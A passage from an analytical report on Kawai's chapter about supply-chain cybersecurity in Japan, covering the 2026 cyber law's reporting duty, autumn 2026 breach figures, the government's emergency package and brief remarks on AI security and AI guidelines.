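The reporting duty is close to the mandatory disclosure he wanted, but it covers only government-designated infrastructure operators, in fields such as electricity and gas. They must report an attack on an important computer "promptly" and file a second report within 30 days, according to 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026). On November 6, 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi asked for the first warning within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. She also told the responsible minister to consider amending the law, which had been in force for five weeks.

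A maker of valves for chip machines would probably not be a designated operator. Selling to a designated operator does not by itself create a duty to notify the government, according to a law firm's newsletter, デジタル・ガバナンス／サイバーセキュリティニュース's *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026). The government can ask suppliers of equipment and software for information about weaknesses in their products, but suppliers only have to make an effort to comply. The theft of the drawings in the example above could therefore fall outside the new system, unless the attacker then reached a designated operator's computers.

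Recorded Future expects better monitoring of designated operators to make their foreign subsidiaries and other suppliers more attractive to attackers as ways in, without reducing the total number of attacks. The company sells information about cyber threats, so it gains from such warnings, and it published this one only a week after the reporting duty began. But the forecast fits Kawai's argument well and is a reason to extend disclosure to suppliers, despite the cost.

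### The breaches of autumn 2026

Reported attacks on Japanese companies rose in the year after Kawai's chapter appeared. Japan's privacy regulator received 2,094 reports of data breaches from April 1 to October 16, 2026, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Of these, 830 came in the first 16 days of October, whereas monthly totals in the spring had been below 200.

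These figures support Kawai's general concern more than his specific one. They cover only personal information, such as customer records, so a company that lost only chip designs would not appear in them. They also do not include the attackers' identities, and criminals seeking money steal customer records at least as readily as governments do.

They are better evidence that one weak supplier can expose many companies. *Double Trouble* points to cloud providers, where a single attack can affect many customers. A separate survey by MM Research Institute found 52 breaches through outsourced services in November, about a fifth of that month's total. Until the summer, there had been fewer than ten a month. In one case, an attack on a service called KARTE led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, as Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports.

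But KARTE's owner, Plaid, is a Japanese company. Kawai concentrates on foreign partners with looser standards and says that Japan's own rules can seem stricter than those elsewhere. Audits of suppliers in Japan might have prevented this breach, but raising ASEAN's standards to Japan's level would not have.

The government responded on November 6 with an emergency package of about 10 billion yen. It includes a "cyber rescue team" for companies under attack and a second team to help vulnerable companies strengthen their defenses, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). The second team could ease the burden on smaller companies, depending on how many it can reach.

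### AI security, misuse and human control

For AI, Kawai mainly recommends security by design, which means building protection into a system from the start instead of adding it later. He gives no examples. The summary of the CONVERGE talks in the volume by Manantan and colleagues lists two attacks that such protection would have to stop. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from. In model inversion, an attacker uses a system's answers to work out what was in that data. If a chip company trained an AI system on its own designs, model inversion could expose them even if nobody opened the design files.

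Security by design has an advantage over audits for small companies, because whoever builds the AI system does much of the work. The builder may charge more to cover the cost, but a parts maker with no security staff would not have to do that work itself.

Protecting AI systems from theft and attack is different from protecting people from the misuse of AI, because a well-protected system can still help a criminal who has an ordinary account. As an example of such misuse, 橋本 (2026), an economy ministry official, writes in *日本と世界のサイバーセキュリティの現状と経済産業省の施策について* that foreign attackers used to give themselves away with clumsy Japanese, but that AI now lets them write emails that look just like those of a real Japanese company. A third problem is keeping AI systems under human control, which means ensuring that they do what their operators intend and that the operators can correct or stop them, even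 when no outsider has attacked or misused them.

Kawai's chapter deals mainly with theft and attack. It does not discuss human control of AI, which is outside its subject of trade, supply chains and cybersecurity, so readers cannot infer his view of that problem from the omission.

He writes that the Japanese government is developing AI guidelines that include security by design, but he does not name them, so it is hard to tell whether they are finished. In January 2024, Japan had already joined Australia and nine other countries in issuing advice on using AI securely. On July 31, 2026, the government adopted unified cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure (清水 and 石川, 2026, *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*). The government also has a package called Project YATA-Shield, a response to the growing abilities of AI, which seems to be more about defending Japan's computers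 against attackers who use AI than about defending AI systems.

Kawai's only known public event on AI safety was the February 2024 symposium on standards, which the Economic Security Research Program (ESRP) held with the British Embassy. Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the keynote, according to RCAST, The University of Tokyo (2024). ESRP listed Kawai as a panelist alongside Mina Takazawa of Microsoft Japan and Naoya Takeishi, a lecturer at RCAST.

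The organizers used "AI safety" broadly. In its announcement, the Economic Security Research Program mentions AI systems trained on material without permission, copyright in AI-generated images, and the handling of personal and confidential information. It describes the symposium as a chance for Britain and Japan to lead the writing of international rules. A note thanking participants shows that the symposium took place, but there seems to be no public record of what Kawai said there.
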